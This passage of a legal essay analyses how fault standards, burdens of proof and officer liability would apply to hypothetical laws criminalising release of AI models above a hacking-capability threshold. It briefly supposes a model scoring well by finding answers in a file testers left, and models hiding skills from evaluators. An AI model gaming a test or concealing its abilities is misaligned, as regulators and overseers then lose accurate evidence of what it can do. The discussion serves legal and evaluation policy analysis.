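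The trial judge refused to allow this defence because companies bear the risk of their own inaccurate tests. The company received a penalty of $8,244,670 for 1,122 days of violations, many of them unrelated to the reagent. A federal appeals court ruled that the defence was available. In *United States of America v. Allegheny Ludlum Corporation*, Judge Becker (2004) explained that under strict liability the government does not have to prove a guilty state of mind, but it must still prove that the company broke its permit. A certified report is strong evidence of an illegal discharge, but the company may still show that the report is wrong. He sent the case back so that the trial court could consider the evidence about the reagent.

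The government had warned that this defence would reward sloppy laboratories. Becker thought the warning was forceful for companies that report too little pollution and blame the laboratory once they are caught, but he saw no reason why a company would deliberately report too much, knowing it would be fined. The government could also still punish bad monitoring as a separate violation. The defence is also hard to win. Judges in earlier New Jersey cases had required direct evidence of an error, and none of the companies had produced enough evidence to reach a trial. One of them had shared samples with outside laboratories for six months and found large differences but no consistent pattern.

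This reasoning would help a developer whose own test overstated its model's ability. Suppose a model scores 60% on a hacking test, and the developer later discovers that the model had found some of the answers in a file the testers left on the network. If the statute depends on real ability, the developer should be able to explain the mistake in court, as the steel company could.

It does not help the developer in the invented case, whose test put the model's ability too low, as in the cases where Becker found the government's argument persuasive. A low reading does not excuse an illegal discharge if strict liability depends on the zinc actually in the river. In the same way, twenty failures in the developer's own test are no excuse if liability depends on the model's real ability.

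His point about motives may also be weaker for AI. A steelmaker gains nothing by overstating its zinc discharges, but an AI company might attract customers or investors by describing its model as extremely capable. A judge might be more suspicious of a company that advertised a high score and then claimed the score was wrong after hearing from a prosecutor.

In criminal water pollution cases, the government must also prove fault, such as negligence or knowledge. Fuentes (2012), a judge on the same appeals court, wrote the opinion in a case against the Atlantic States Cast Iron Pipe Company and four of its managers. After an eight-month trial, a jury had convicted them of crimes including conspiracy to break pollution and worker safety laws and attempts to cover up what they had done. Much of the appeal concerned how the trial judge had explained negligence and knowledge to the jury. Those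 questions did not arise for Allegheny Ludlum, because the civil penalties required no fault.

Koorse (1989) argued that the Constitution requires the Environmental Protection Agency to account for variability in laboratory measurements when it writes regulations, and that its attempts so far were inadequate. He was a lawyer in private practice, and his article grew out of a speech on behalf of an electricity industry group. The appeals court in the Allegheny Ludlum case required much less, allowing a company to prove a particular laboratory error. The hemp rules go further than the court did, giving every grower the benefit of the laboratory's uncertainty without requiring proof of an error.

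### What the laboratories had

Alcohol, THC and zinc are measured in defined units. Lawmakers can argue about whether the blood alcohol limit for drivers should be 0.10% or 0.08% without arguing about what a gram of alcohol is. Hacking ability has no such unit, and a score means little unless the test conditions are known.

Laboratories also have accepted methods. The hemp rules mention gas and liquid chromatography, which separate the compounds in a sample so that the laboratory can measure each one. The laboratory can check its equipment with a sample of known strength. Evaluators have no reference model with a certified level of hacking ability. They could train a model to hide a skill they know it has, then see whether a second team can bring it out. That would be a useful check on the second team, but a model might hide or lack a skill in other ways.

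A known-strength sample also helps a laboratory estimate its errors, whereas AI evaluators can calculate only the error due to chance. In the invented case, the developer's twenty failures give a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 16% for the model's success rate, but the regulator later measured 30%. The developer's interval may still have been correct for the tools the developer used, but the developer could not have used any formula to calculate how often the model would succeed with better tools.

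A second laboratory can test half of the same water sample. If the results differ, chemists can look for a cause such as a contaminated reagent, because the water contains one true amount of zinc. Two AI teams, however, may get different results and both be right about their own test. Such disagreement is probably the easiest of the problems to fix, because a saved model is easier to copy than a water sample is to preserve, and a regulator could give a second team the same network and tools. The main obstacles are cost and secrecy.

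A legislature could largely solve all these problems by making the crime depend on the score from one standard test. Evaluators could then repeat the measurement, and a defendant could check it. But the score would still need a convincing link to danger. When California's judges upheld the 0.10% blood-alcohol limit, they cited studies in which every driver at that level had lost some ability to drive. No comparable research links a 50% score on a hacking test to the number of hospitals or power companies that criminals will attack.

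For more than a decade in California, a blood alcohol level of 0.10% created only a presumption of intoxication, which the driver could dispute. The legislature made driving at that level a crime after courts had become used to the figure. The compute figure in the EU AI Act also creates only a presumption that can be disputed. A legislature could treat a capability score the same way until evaluators know how well it predicts real attacks, although AI models may change too quickly for any test to last a decade.

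### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

Besides the temporary bans at issue in Touby, Congress passed a law in 1986 to deal with makers who slightly alter banned drugs. Under this law, courts treat an altered drug as a banned one if its makers intend people to consume it and it is similar enough to a drug on the strictest lists. There are two tests for similarity, and neither sets a numerical threshold. The altered drug's chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug. It must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does.

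The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden supplied a video store in Virginia with "bath salts", white powders that he compared to cocaine and crystal meth. Some of his labels said that the contents were "not for human consumption" or did not contain certain listed drugs or their analogues. At trial, McFadden said he had not known that the law covered his powders. The judge told the jury that it was enough if he had knowingly sold a substance with the relevant effects and meant people to consume it. The jury convicted him on all nine counts.

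The U.S. Supreme Court held that the judge had required too little proof of what McFadden knew. The prosecution had to show either that he knew the powder was a controlled substance, even if he had no idea which one, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the 1986 law. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the judge's mistake had made a difference. Prosecutors can prove knowledge indirectly, for example by showing that a dealer hid his activities or knew that the product gave a similar high.

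McFadden had also argued that the statute would be too vague on any reading except his own. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the knowledge requirement was clear from the text, and that such a requirement reduces vagueness in any case. It did not have to decide whether "substantially similar" would be clear enough without that requirement. The case therefore supports a similarity standard mainly when it is paired with a demanding fault element.

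An AI version of such a law could put a model in the higher tier if its hacking ability is substantially similar to that of a model on an official list, and punish only developers who know about the similarity. They could learn of it from the regulator's classification of the model or from their own tests. Advertising would also be useful evidence of knowledge. A company that tells customers its model hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra would struggle to convince a jury that it didn't know, even if its terms of service banned hacking.

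Chief Justice John Roberts would have required more, because he thought that a dealer who knows what a drug is may still not know that the government controls it. His example was two cough suppressants, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone. Only hydrocodone is controlled, and most people would have to guess which one. A developer could be in the same position if a regulator changed the list every few months. Publishing the list and notifying developers directly would remove most of this difficulty.

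Comparing two models may be easier than comparing two molecules. Chemists have no agreed scale for how similar two structures are, so expert witnesses can reasonably disagree. AI evaluators can give both models the same tasks and tools and count the successes. The listed model also gives evaluators a sample of known strength, which they otherwise lack. If the developer in the invented case had tested a listed model alongside its own, and the listed model had also failed all twenty tries, the developer would have learned before release that its test was too weak to rely on.

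The method has limits because the same tools may suit one model better than the other. The developer would also need access to a rival's model without the safeguards that block hacking, and a regulator would probably have to arrange that access. The number of similar models would also grow quickly. Unlike drug analogues, which dealers choose for their resemblance to banned drugs, ordinary models will reach the level of today's strongest through general progress in AI. The regulator would have to remove old models from the list, or the higher tier would eventually include nearly every model on the market.

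The drug law is probably the closer analogy for manipulation and automated research, where evaluators have no agreed unit of measurement but may still be able to judge that one model is about as capable as another. For hacking, a published test with a margin for error, like the one for hemp, gives developers better notice. Regulators could still include a listed model in that test to check that the testing tools work.

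A knowledge requirement would protect the honest developer in the invented case, but also a company that deliberately avoided finding out. Even McFadden asked for less on appeal, arguing that the jury should have to find that he knew what he was selling, strongly suspected it, or had deliberately avoided finding out.

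## Fault and mistake when a model is placed in the wrong tier

Any test that sorts models into two tiers will put some of them in the wrong one. A fault element determines which of those mistakes are crimes, but the mistakes still cause losses. Who bears the losses depends on whether the model was placed too high or too low.

| Outcome | What happens | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly high | A dangerous model gets strong safeguards | The developer pays for them, and users lose some functions, as the legislature intended |
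| Correctly low | A safer model gets light safeguards | The public bears the smaller risk that the legislature accepted |
| Under-classified | A dangerous model gets light safeguards | The public, and also the developer if the error is a crime |
| Over-classified | A safer model gets strong safeguards | The developer, and users such as security staff who wanted the model to look for flaws in their own networks |

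Placing a model in too high a tier immediately costs the developer money. Placing it in too low a tier may do no harm if nobody misuses the model, or it may lead to misuse that disables a hospital's network. Convicting the developer does not repair the network, although it may make other developers more careful.

### What a safety margin costs

A legislature can shift losses from the public to developers by building a safety margin into the test. Suppose a model belongs in the higher tier if its true success rate is at least 50%, and evaluators estimate that rate with a 100-task test. They draw the tasks at random from a large pool, give the model one try at each, and use the tools that the law prescribes. The model does not hide its ability. Under those assumptions, chance alone produces these errors:

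| Rule | A model with a true rate of 55% lands in the lower tier | A model with a true rate of 45% lands in the higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, higher tier from 50 successes | 13% | 18% |
| 100 tasks, higher tier from 40 successes | 0.1% | 87% |
| 1,000 tasks, higher tier from 500 successes | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Lowering the cut-off to 40 successes almost eliminates under-classification of the 55% model, but nearly always over-classifies the 45% model. The change barely affects much weaker models, since one with a true rate of 30% would reach that cut-off only about 2% of the time.

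Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on which models developers build. If 90 models have a true rate of 45% and 10 have a true rate of 55%, the margin would prevent one or two under-classifications and cause about 60 extra over-classifications. That may be acceptable if the higher tier requires a monitoring system that costs little, but it would be hard to justify if models in the higher tier were banned.

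A longer test reduces both errors, so it is better than a margin if the regulator can write enough tasks. But it helps little with models very close to the line. A model with a true success rate of 51% would still score below 500 on a 1,000-task test about a quarter of the time.

The table also leaves out poor elicitation, which usually makes a model look weaker than it is. If weak tools reduce the 55% model's success rate to 40% during the test, it will land in the lower tier about 97% of the time with a cut-off of 50 and 46% of the time with a cut-off of 40. A margin helps, but a longer test with the same weak tools would only make evaluators more confident in the wrong result.

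Developers may add their own margin if the law doesn't. If a model scores 45 out of 100, and every true rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is roughly a one-in-six chance that the true rate is 50% or more. An officer who could go to prison for under-classification, but not for over-classification, would probably choose the stronger safeguards. The legislature may welcome that caution, but it should realise that strict criminal liability adds a safety margin that the statute doesn't state, and that the size of this margin depends on how much officers fear prison.

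### Statutes without a stated fault element

Legislatures sometimes define a crime without mentioning fault, and courts must then decide whether they meant to punish honest mistakes. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994). Federal agents tested an AR-15 from Harold Staples's home, and it fired more than one shot with a single pull of the trigger. That made it a machine gun, which the law required him to register. Staples testified that the rifle had never fired automatically for him and often malfunctioned even when firing one shot at a time.

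The trial judge told the jury it was enough that Staples knew he had a dangerous device of a type likely to be regulated. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made his rifle a machine gun, even though the statute did not mention knowledge.

The government had relied on earlier cases about "public welfare" offences, in which people who handle things like narcotics or hand grenades must find out at their own risk whether the law covers them. The Court answered that Americans have long owned guns lawfully, so a gun owner has less reason than a grenade owner to expect strict regulation. It said it would hesitate to assume that Congress wanted to imprison a driver whose car started to exceed the emissions limit between inspections. It also gave weight to the ten-year maximum sentence, because public welfare offences had traditionally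 carried light penalties.

A prosecutor would compare a frontier model to a grenade, because its developer knows that it may be dangerous and that regulators are interested in it. The developer would compare it to the rifle, because companies lawfully release AI models all the time and only a hidden feature made this release a crime. The developer probably has the better argument if the crime carries a long prison sentence. But the Court called its holding narrow, and the ruling did not settle the law even for other weapons. In *Application of Staples v. United States*, Keeney (1996), then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told prosecutors that appeals courts disagreed about whether the ruling covered every type of firearm in the same Act.

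The U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a person's legal status in *Rehaif v. United States* (2019). Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, and his university dismissed him for poor grades. He later fired two guns at a shooting range, and prosecutors charged him with possessing them while he was in the country unlawfully. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his status was unlawful, because that status was the "crucial element" separating innocent conduct from a crime. A model's tier would also separate innocent conduct from a crime under a law that lets anyone release a lower-tier model but punishes releasing a higher-tier one without certain safeguards. If the statute uses the word "knowingly", a court would probably require proof that the developer knew the facts that put its model in the higher tier.

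English courts also presume that a crime requires fault. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a schoolteacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in a farmhouse without her knowledge. Lord Scarman set out the limits of this presumption in *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984). The presumption is especially strong for "truly criminal" offences. Courts may set it aside only if the statute clearly requires this, the subject is one of social concern such as public safety, and strict liability would encourage people to be more vigilant.

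The Gammon case followed a collapse at a construction site in Hong Kong. Prosecutors charged people involved in the work with departing from the approved plans in a "material" way, an offence punishable by up to three years in prison. There was no evidence that the defendants had realised the departure was material, but the judges decided that the prosecution did not have to prove that they had. ControlAI's British draft also uses the word "material", to describe improvements in precursor skills. A prosecutor could argue that a developer who meant to improve a model's hacking ability is guilty even if it thought the improvement too small to be material. The draft's life sentence would be a strong reason for a court to reject that argument.

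The vigilance condition could also help a developer whose testing was as good as anyone's. In *Lim Chin Aik v The Queen* (1962), prosecutors in Singapore charged a man with remaining there after a minister banned him from entering, although nobody had shown that he could have learned of the ban. The judges said that strict liability makes sense only if defendants can do something to promote compliance. Otherwise, it only punishes "a luckless victim". If no test available in April could have revealed a model's ability, punishing its developer would not have made anyone test better then. Punishment might still make developers more cautious about releasing models at all, and a prosecutor would say that this is its purpose.

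### The same model under four standards

Suppose the developer in the invented case releases its model after twenty failures, and the regulator later proves that the model belonged in the higher tier on that day. The developer's files could show any of three versions of what happened before release. In the careful version, evaluators used the same tools as other leading companies, and nobody raised a concern. In the warned version, an engineer emailed the release manager that newer tools at other companies might well change the result, and the manager went ahead without trying them. In the untested version, nobody ran a hacking test.

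| Fault standard | Careful developer | Warned developer | Untested developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Negligence | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Probably guilty |
| Recklessness | Not guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty only if somebody realised there was a serious risk |
| Knowledge | Not guilty | Probably not guilty | Not guilty unless wilfully blind |

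Under strict liability, the trial would be almost entirely about the regulator's test, and the email would matter mostly at sentencing. This would save the prosecution a lot of effort, but the jury would return the same verdict for a careful developer as for one that never checked which tier its model belonged in.

Under a negligence standard, the court would examine how the developer tested the model. The prosecutor would call experts to describe what competent evaluators were doing at the time, and would point out that further testing is cheap. A successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK AI Security Institute's network typically cost $168. At that price, a hundred more tries would cost about $17,000, a tiny sum next to the cost of training a frontier model. But a hundred more tries with the wrong tools might all have failed too. The prosecutor would have a stronger argument that the developer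 should have used better tools, but that argument depends on who had them in April.

A recklessness standard shifts the question to what people actually thought. In R v G (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn out, but it spread and caused about £1 million of damage. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases* explains that the House of Lords held a person to be reckless about a result only if he is aware of the risk, and the boys were not. An experienced release manager would find it harder than two children to persuade a jury that they were unaware of the risk. Still, under this standard an overconfident manager who sincerely dismissed the risk is less likely to be convicted than a thoughtful one who worried about it and went ahead. The British draft's wider definition of recklessness avoids that result.

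In the warned version, the verdict could also differ from person to person. The release manager read the email and took the risk, while the engineer tried to prevent it and the chief executive may never have heard about it. In American federal cases, courts generally attribute an employee's state of mind to the company if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. The company could therefore be guilty because of the manager alone.

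Knowledge is the hardest standard for the prosecution to meet, and a statute that requires knowledge of the model's true ability might not reach a developer that saw a score just above the threshold. Suppose the developer had run the 100-task test and its model had solved 53 tasks. If every true rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the model's true rate is at least 50% is a little under three in four. The developer has good reason to think that its model belongs in the higher tier, but it doesn't know this in any ordinary sense. The legislature could fix this by making the score the relevant fact, because anyone who has read the test report knows the score.

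The relevant knowledge may also be split among a company's employees. One team may know that the model does much better with new tools, another may know the cut-off, and the manager who approves the release may know neither. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's own, but other courts have been reluctant to do this, especially when the crime requires specific intent.

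Once the regulator sends the developer its six successes, continuing to offer the model with light safeguards looks much more like a knowing violation. The developer might sincerely believe that the regulator made a mistake, but that excuse would become less believable with every further test that supported the regulator's finding.

### Officers who never saw the test

American law has a separate basis for convicting senior managers. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the head of a company that had shipped misbranded and adulterated drugs, without requiring proof that he knew of any wrongdoing. The ruling applies to people with "a responsible share" in the forbidden transaction.

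In United States v. Park (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule to John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found signs of rodents in the company's Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. But officials had warned him about similar conditions in Philadelphia the year before, and mostly the same people were responsible for both warehouses. The Court restored his conviction because he had the authority to prevent the problem and had failed to do so. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

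An AI company's chief executive has at least as much power over a release as Park had over a warehouse. Under the same rule, the chief executive in the warned version could be guilty without having seen the engineer's email, and an earlier warning about weak tests would make the case much easier to prove. The Court also said that the food law does not require what is "objectively impossible", so the chief executive in the careful version could argue that nobody in the company was able to discover the model's ability.

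The 20-year prison sentence in the American superintelligence bill is far harsher than the $250 fine in *Park*. The bill requires at least recklessness, and *Staples* suggests that courts would resist imposing heavy sentences on managers who did not know the facts. The *Park* rule would better suit a minor offence of failing to supervise tests, punished by a fine or a short ban from management.

ControlAI's draft would treat an individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it too. That could include a middle manager, or even the engineer who wrote the warning and then helped with the release. Individuals have a defence only if they did not intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, could not reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The engineer would fail the second condition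 because she had noticed the problem, unless she refused to help. The draft's planned whistleblower protection might cover her if she reported the release.

### Mistakes of fact and mistakes of law

A developer that says a test showed its model was weak is claiming a mistake of fact. Courts are far less forgiving of mistakes of law, such as a developer's belief that a capability did not count toward the tier.

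The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971) shows the difference between a mistake of fact and a mistake of law. A company shipped sulfuric acid and another acid without describing them as "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a regulation required. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" such a regulation. The Court held that, to be guilty, the company had to know it was shipping dangerous acid but did not have to know the regulation existed. Someone who honestly believed the acid was distilled water would not be guilty.

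Three justices dissented because they read "knowingly violates" literally, as requiring knowledge of the rule. They added that the ruling would matter little to regular shippers, since a jury would easily infer that people in the business knew the rules. The burden would fall on someone who sent a single package in a lifetime. Frontier developers are like the regular shippers, and could hardly claim that they had never heard of the law. Hobbyists who modify a published model would deserve more sympathy, but ignorance of the law would not be a defence for them either.

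Capability thresholds make it easy to confuse mistakes of law with mistakes of fact. Suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks on a single try and 80 with five tries at each. The statute's threshold is 50 tasks, and a court later decides that its wording allows five tries. A developer that knew both scores but believed only single tries counted has made a mistake of law, however technical it may seem. It would usually have no defence, even if good lawyers had agreed with it. Another developer whose faulty software reported 45 successes instead of 80 on the five-try test has made a mistake of fact, and would escape liability under any standard that requires knowledge. Both developers released the same dangerous model, and the first may have been more careful than the second.

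Clear drafting is developers' main protection against misreading the statute. In extreme cases, the vagueness doctrine and the rule of lenity may also protect those who misread it.

There is an exception for what lawyers call collateral questions of law. The government had to prove that Rehaif knew his immigration status, even though that status is a legal matter. The same could be true if an AI statute punished a person who knowingly released a model "that the regulator has placed in the higher tier". A developer that wrongly believed an appeal had suspended the regulator's decision would be mistaken about its model's legal status and might have a defence, but a developer that misread the criminal statute itself would have none.

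In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court went further, holding that prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew a prescription was unauthorised or intended it to be. Prosecutors had accused two doctors of prescribing drugs outside the limits of their authority. Federal law makes it a crime to distribute those drugs "except as authorized", and whether a prescription was authorised depended on vague language about a "legitimate medical purpose" and the usual course of professional practice. The Court reasoned that valid and invalid prescriptions can be hard to tell apart, and that a strong fault requirement reduces the risk of deterring doctors from treatment that is lawful but close to the legal limit.

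The government had proposed asking instead whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to act properly. The Court rejected this test because it would make guilt depend on the mind of an imaginary reasonable doctor. It was not persuaded by the warning that bad doctors would escape by claiming eccentric views of their authority.

*Ruan* would be very useful to a developer charged under a statute that allowed the release of powerful models only "with appropriate safeguards". Engineers disagree about which safeguards are appropriate, much as doctors disagree about treatment, so a court might require proof that the developer knew its safeguards were inadequate. The less reasonable the developer's claimed belief, though, the harder it would be to convince a jury that the developer held it. The result would also depend on the statute's wording and structure. A law that banned release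 with "fewer than two monitoring systems" would leave the developer little room or need for this argument.

Legislatures can also excuse honest legal mistakes. Congress did so for some tax crimes, where courts have read "willfully" to exclude people who misunderstand in good faith what they owe. A similar rule might be sensible for the first few years of an AI statute, while the meaning of its terms is unsettled, but it would also give companies a reason to prefer lawyers who read their duties narrowly.

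### The incentive not to test

If the offence requires knowledge, a company can benefit from not testing its model. Suppose two companies have identical models with a true success rate of 55%, which is high enough to require safeguards. The first company tests its model, learns this, and must then pay for safeguards or risk prison. The second saves the cost of both the test and the safeguards, and commits no crime because it doesn't know its model's success rate.

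The problem is less serious for abilities that companies want to sell. A company that markets its model to security firms will measure its hacking skill anyway. In *Staples*, the Court similarly did not expect a defendant's knowledge to be very hard to prove, partly because anyone who fires a machine gun discovers what it is. But few customers ask for help with biological weapons, so a developer has much less commercial reason to find out whether its model could provide it.

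Courts have a partial answer in the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people who deliberately avoid the truth as if they knew it. The modern American test comes from Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. A Hong Kong manufacturer bought a French company's fryer abroad, without American patent markings, and copied it. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that it had copied the design. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning about it, and found that the manufacturer met both conditions.

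In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, the Supreme Court held that defendants can be treated as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that this test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. An AI company could meet the test if, for example, it expected its model to pass a hacking threshold and gave its evaluators a weaker version to avoid confirming this.

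A developer whose model scored 45 out of 100 might see a one-in-six chance that it belongs in the higher tier. That is a serious risk but hardly a "high probability", so the developer could stop testing without being wilfully blind, though it might still be reckless. A score of 53 comes much closer to a high probability, but it is unclear whether declining to run a longer test is a deliberate step or merely inaction. The Court said that wilful blindness requires "active efforts". Cancelling a scheduled test would probably count, but never scheduling one might not.

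The legislature could create a separate offence of failing to test, which would require every developer above a compute threshold to run a named set of tests before release and keep the results. A developer can know whether it has done this, whatever the tests reveal, so the duty gives much better notice than one based on the model's true ability. It could also make knowledge easier to prove. In a 1952 case about a trucking company that took dangerous cargo through a tunnel, the Supreme Court said that prosecutors could prove a knowing violation by showing that the company wilfully neglected its duty to look for a safer route.

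A duty to test would create its own uncertainties. If it requires "adequate" testing, a jury must decide what was adequate, and the developer faces the same problems as under a negligence standard. If it lists exact tests, a developer can run them with little effort and ignore signs of danger that the tests don't cover. The legislature must also decide how large an update has to be before the developer must test again. A weekly change to a model's style probably shouldn't trigger a month of hacking exercises, but several small changes together might warrant new tests.

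Under ControlAI's draft, a developer that refuses an official evaluation without a reasonable excuse faces up to two years in prison, while the main offence carries a life sentence. An executive who strongly suspects that the evaluation would prove the main offence has a reason to refuse it and risk the smaller penalty. Raising that penalty would reduce the temptation, but companies that refuse for less sinister reasons, such as protecting a customer's data, would face it too. It would be more precise to let the court treat an unexplained refusal as evidence of what the developer believed.

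The draft would also require the Home Secretary to create a scheme so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting accidental results, provided that they had taken prescribed precautions. A developer that found an unexpected hacking ability could then report it without giving prosecutors a case against it. However, the Act would come into force three months after the bill became law, while the Home Secretary would have six months to make the scheme's rules. For up to three months, a developer might have to choose between reporting a bad result and protecting itself from prosecution.

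## Burdens of proof and reliance on regulators or outside evaluators

Two statutes can set the same threshold and the same penalty and still convict different developers, because they differ in who has to prove the model's tier. Suppose it is a crime, with no fault element, to release a higher-tier model without certain safeguards. A model belongs in the higher tier if its true success rate is at least 50%, and the only evidence is one test of 100 tasks. If every true rate seemed equally likely before the test, the results would be roughly these:

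| Score | Chance that the model belongs in the higher tier | Prosecution must prove the higher tier beyond reasonable doubt | Developer must prove that the lower tier is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 16% | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| 53 | 72% | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 65 | Over 99% | Guilty | Guilty |

The evidence about the model that scored 53 is the same in both trials. A legislature can also shift the risk of error by protecting developers who relied on official advice, having a regulator classify models, or punishing only those who disobey a direct order.

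### Making the developer prove a defence

A reverse burden, which English lawyers call a legal burden, makes the defendant prove a defence, usually on the balance of probabilities. An evidential burden is much lighter, because the defendant only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Self-defence works this way (Green and Moody, 2021, *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*). A developer with an evidential burden could show the jury its test records, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the testing was careless.

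Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud places a legal burden of proof on the company. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, its defence depends on the procedures it had at the time of the fraud. The same timing rule would help an AI developer whose testing was good by April's standards but looks poor by September's. A company also has a defence if it proves that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any procedures.

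The Act also requires the government to publish guidance on suitable procedures. According to a commentary by 2BR, prosecutors consider this guidance when deciding whether to bring charges and when presenting a case. Slabe's proposed AI offence borrows the reversed burden of proof from section 199 but doesn't include official guidance, which developers would probably need even more than banks do.

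Glover (2006), in *Sheldrake Regulatory Offences and Reverse Legal Burdens of Proof*, argues that the choice between making a fact part of the crime and making it part of a defence can express a moral view, even when it looks like a matter of wording. Glover quotes an old illustration that "all animals have four legs except gorillas" means the same as "all animals which are not gorillas have four legs". A legislature could likewise ban the release of higher-tier models without safeguards, or ban the release of any large model without them unless the developer proves that the model belongs in the lower tier. The second version treats releasing any large model without safeguards as wrong in itself, and a low tier as an excuse.

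### When English courts accept a reverse burden

In R v Davies (2002), the owner of a plant-hire firm was prosecuted after a reversing digger crushed a subcontractor working for him. He had to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more to keep people safe. The judges admitted that a jury might convict him while still doubting whether he could have done more. They accepted this because he had chosen to run a business in a regulated field, knew what precautions he had taken and did not face prison, and because the prosecution first had to prove that he had exposed someone to risk.

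Parliament later added a prison sentence of up to two years, but the burden remained. In *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021), a nursing-home company and its director, charged after scalding bathwater killed a resident, argued that they should have only an evidential burden. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal, mainly because the House of Lords had approved the Davies decision after the prison sentence was introduced.

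The House of Lords distinguished between two other defences in 2004. One case involved a driver named Sheldrake, who was convicted of being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit. He had a defence if he proved that he was unlikely to drive before he sobered up. The Lords upheld this legal burden. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* explains that they did so partly because the driver was much better placed to prove his own plans than the prosecution was to disprove them.

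The other defendant faced up to ten years in prison for belonging to a banned terrorist organisation. His defence required him to prove that he had taken no part in its activities since the ban. *Evidential or legal burdens on the defence* (2004), a post on a New Zealand law blog, quotes Lord Bingham's view that this might be "all but impossible" to prove, because terrorist groups keep no minutes and their members are unlikely to testify. The Lords reduced the burden to an evidential one.

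The House of Lords had taken a similar approach in R v Lambert (2001), where a man caught with a bag of cocaine, and facing a possible life sentence, said he didn't know what was in it. According to the Law Gazette, the Lords read the drug law as imposing only an evidential burden, but Lambert lost his appeal because the Human Rights Act did not apply to his earlier trial.

Like the plant-hire owner, an AI developer has chosen a risky business. It also holds the records of its own tests, so it seems fair to make it prove which tests it ran. If it had to prove that a model lacks an ability, its position would be closer to that of the terrorism defendant, because this is more like proving that one never went to a secret meeting. Even two hundred failed attempts can't rule out success with better tools. An English court would therefore be more likely to accept a legal burden on the quality of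 the testing than on the model's tier.

### The American rule

American courts pay more attention to how the legislature has defined the crime. The defendant in *Patterson v. New York* (1977) had shot his estranged wife's companion. Prosecutors had to prove that Patterson killed intentionally, but he had to prove the "extreme emotional disturbance" that would reduce murder to manslaughter. The US Supreme Court allowed this because the disturbance was not part of New York's definition of murder. Two years earlier, it had rejected a Maine rule that presumed malice, part of that state's definition of murder, unless the defendant proved that he had acted in the heat of passion after sudden provocation.

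Congress could therefore probably make it a crime to release any model above a compute threshold without safeguards, with a defence for developers who prove that their model's capabilities are low. It could not make high capability part of the crime and then require the jury to presume it from the compute figure unless the developer proved otherwise. The two laws would put a developer in much the same position, which is roughly why three justices dissented. Justice Lewis Powell complained that the majority had handed legislatures much of the Court's responsibility for protecting the presumption of innocence. The majority replied that the Constitution limits how far legislatures can relabel elements of a crime as defences, but it didn't define those limits precisely.

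### The British bill's presumption

Clause 8 of ControlAI's draft requires a court to presume a substantial risk of superintelligence once prosecutors prove a material improvement in a precursor skill. The clause doesn't specify whether the developer can rebut this presumption. The next subsection, on developers who ignore the prescribed precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". A prosecutor could argue that the drafters left those words out of the presumption on purpose, and that no evidence can therefore rebut it.

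A British court would probably resist that reading. European human rights law permits presumptions against a defendant only within reasonable limits, and Lord Bingham's 2004 judgment said the relevant factors include the defendant's chance to rebut the presumption and the importance of what is at stake. Where the developer faces a possible life sentence, judges would probably let it raise evidence that the risk was small and then require the prosecution to prove otherwise.

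This would help a company whose coding model accidentally became slightly better at hacking, because the company could call experts to testify that the model was nowhere near superintelligence. It would not help the security firm that set out to improve a model's hacking, because clause 7 already treats that work as facilitating superintelligence.

### Would an honest evaluation meet the clause 22 defence?

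Suppose an engineer helps train a better coding model. Before release, she tests whether it can hack, and it fails all twenty tries, as the previous model did. Government experts later find a material improvement in its hacking ability, using tools that were available at the time. A court convicts the company of recklessness, and prosecutors charge the engineer as someone "partly responsible".

She would have to meet all three conditions of the defence for individuals in clause 22. Her honest test is good evidence that she did not intend to take part in an offence, which is the first condition. It is weaker evidence for the other two, that she took all reasonable steps and that she could not reasonably have known she was taking part in activities that "would or might" amount to an offence.

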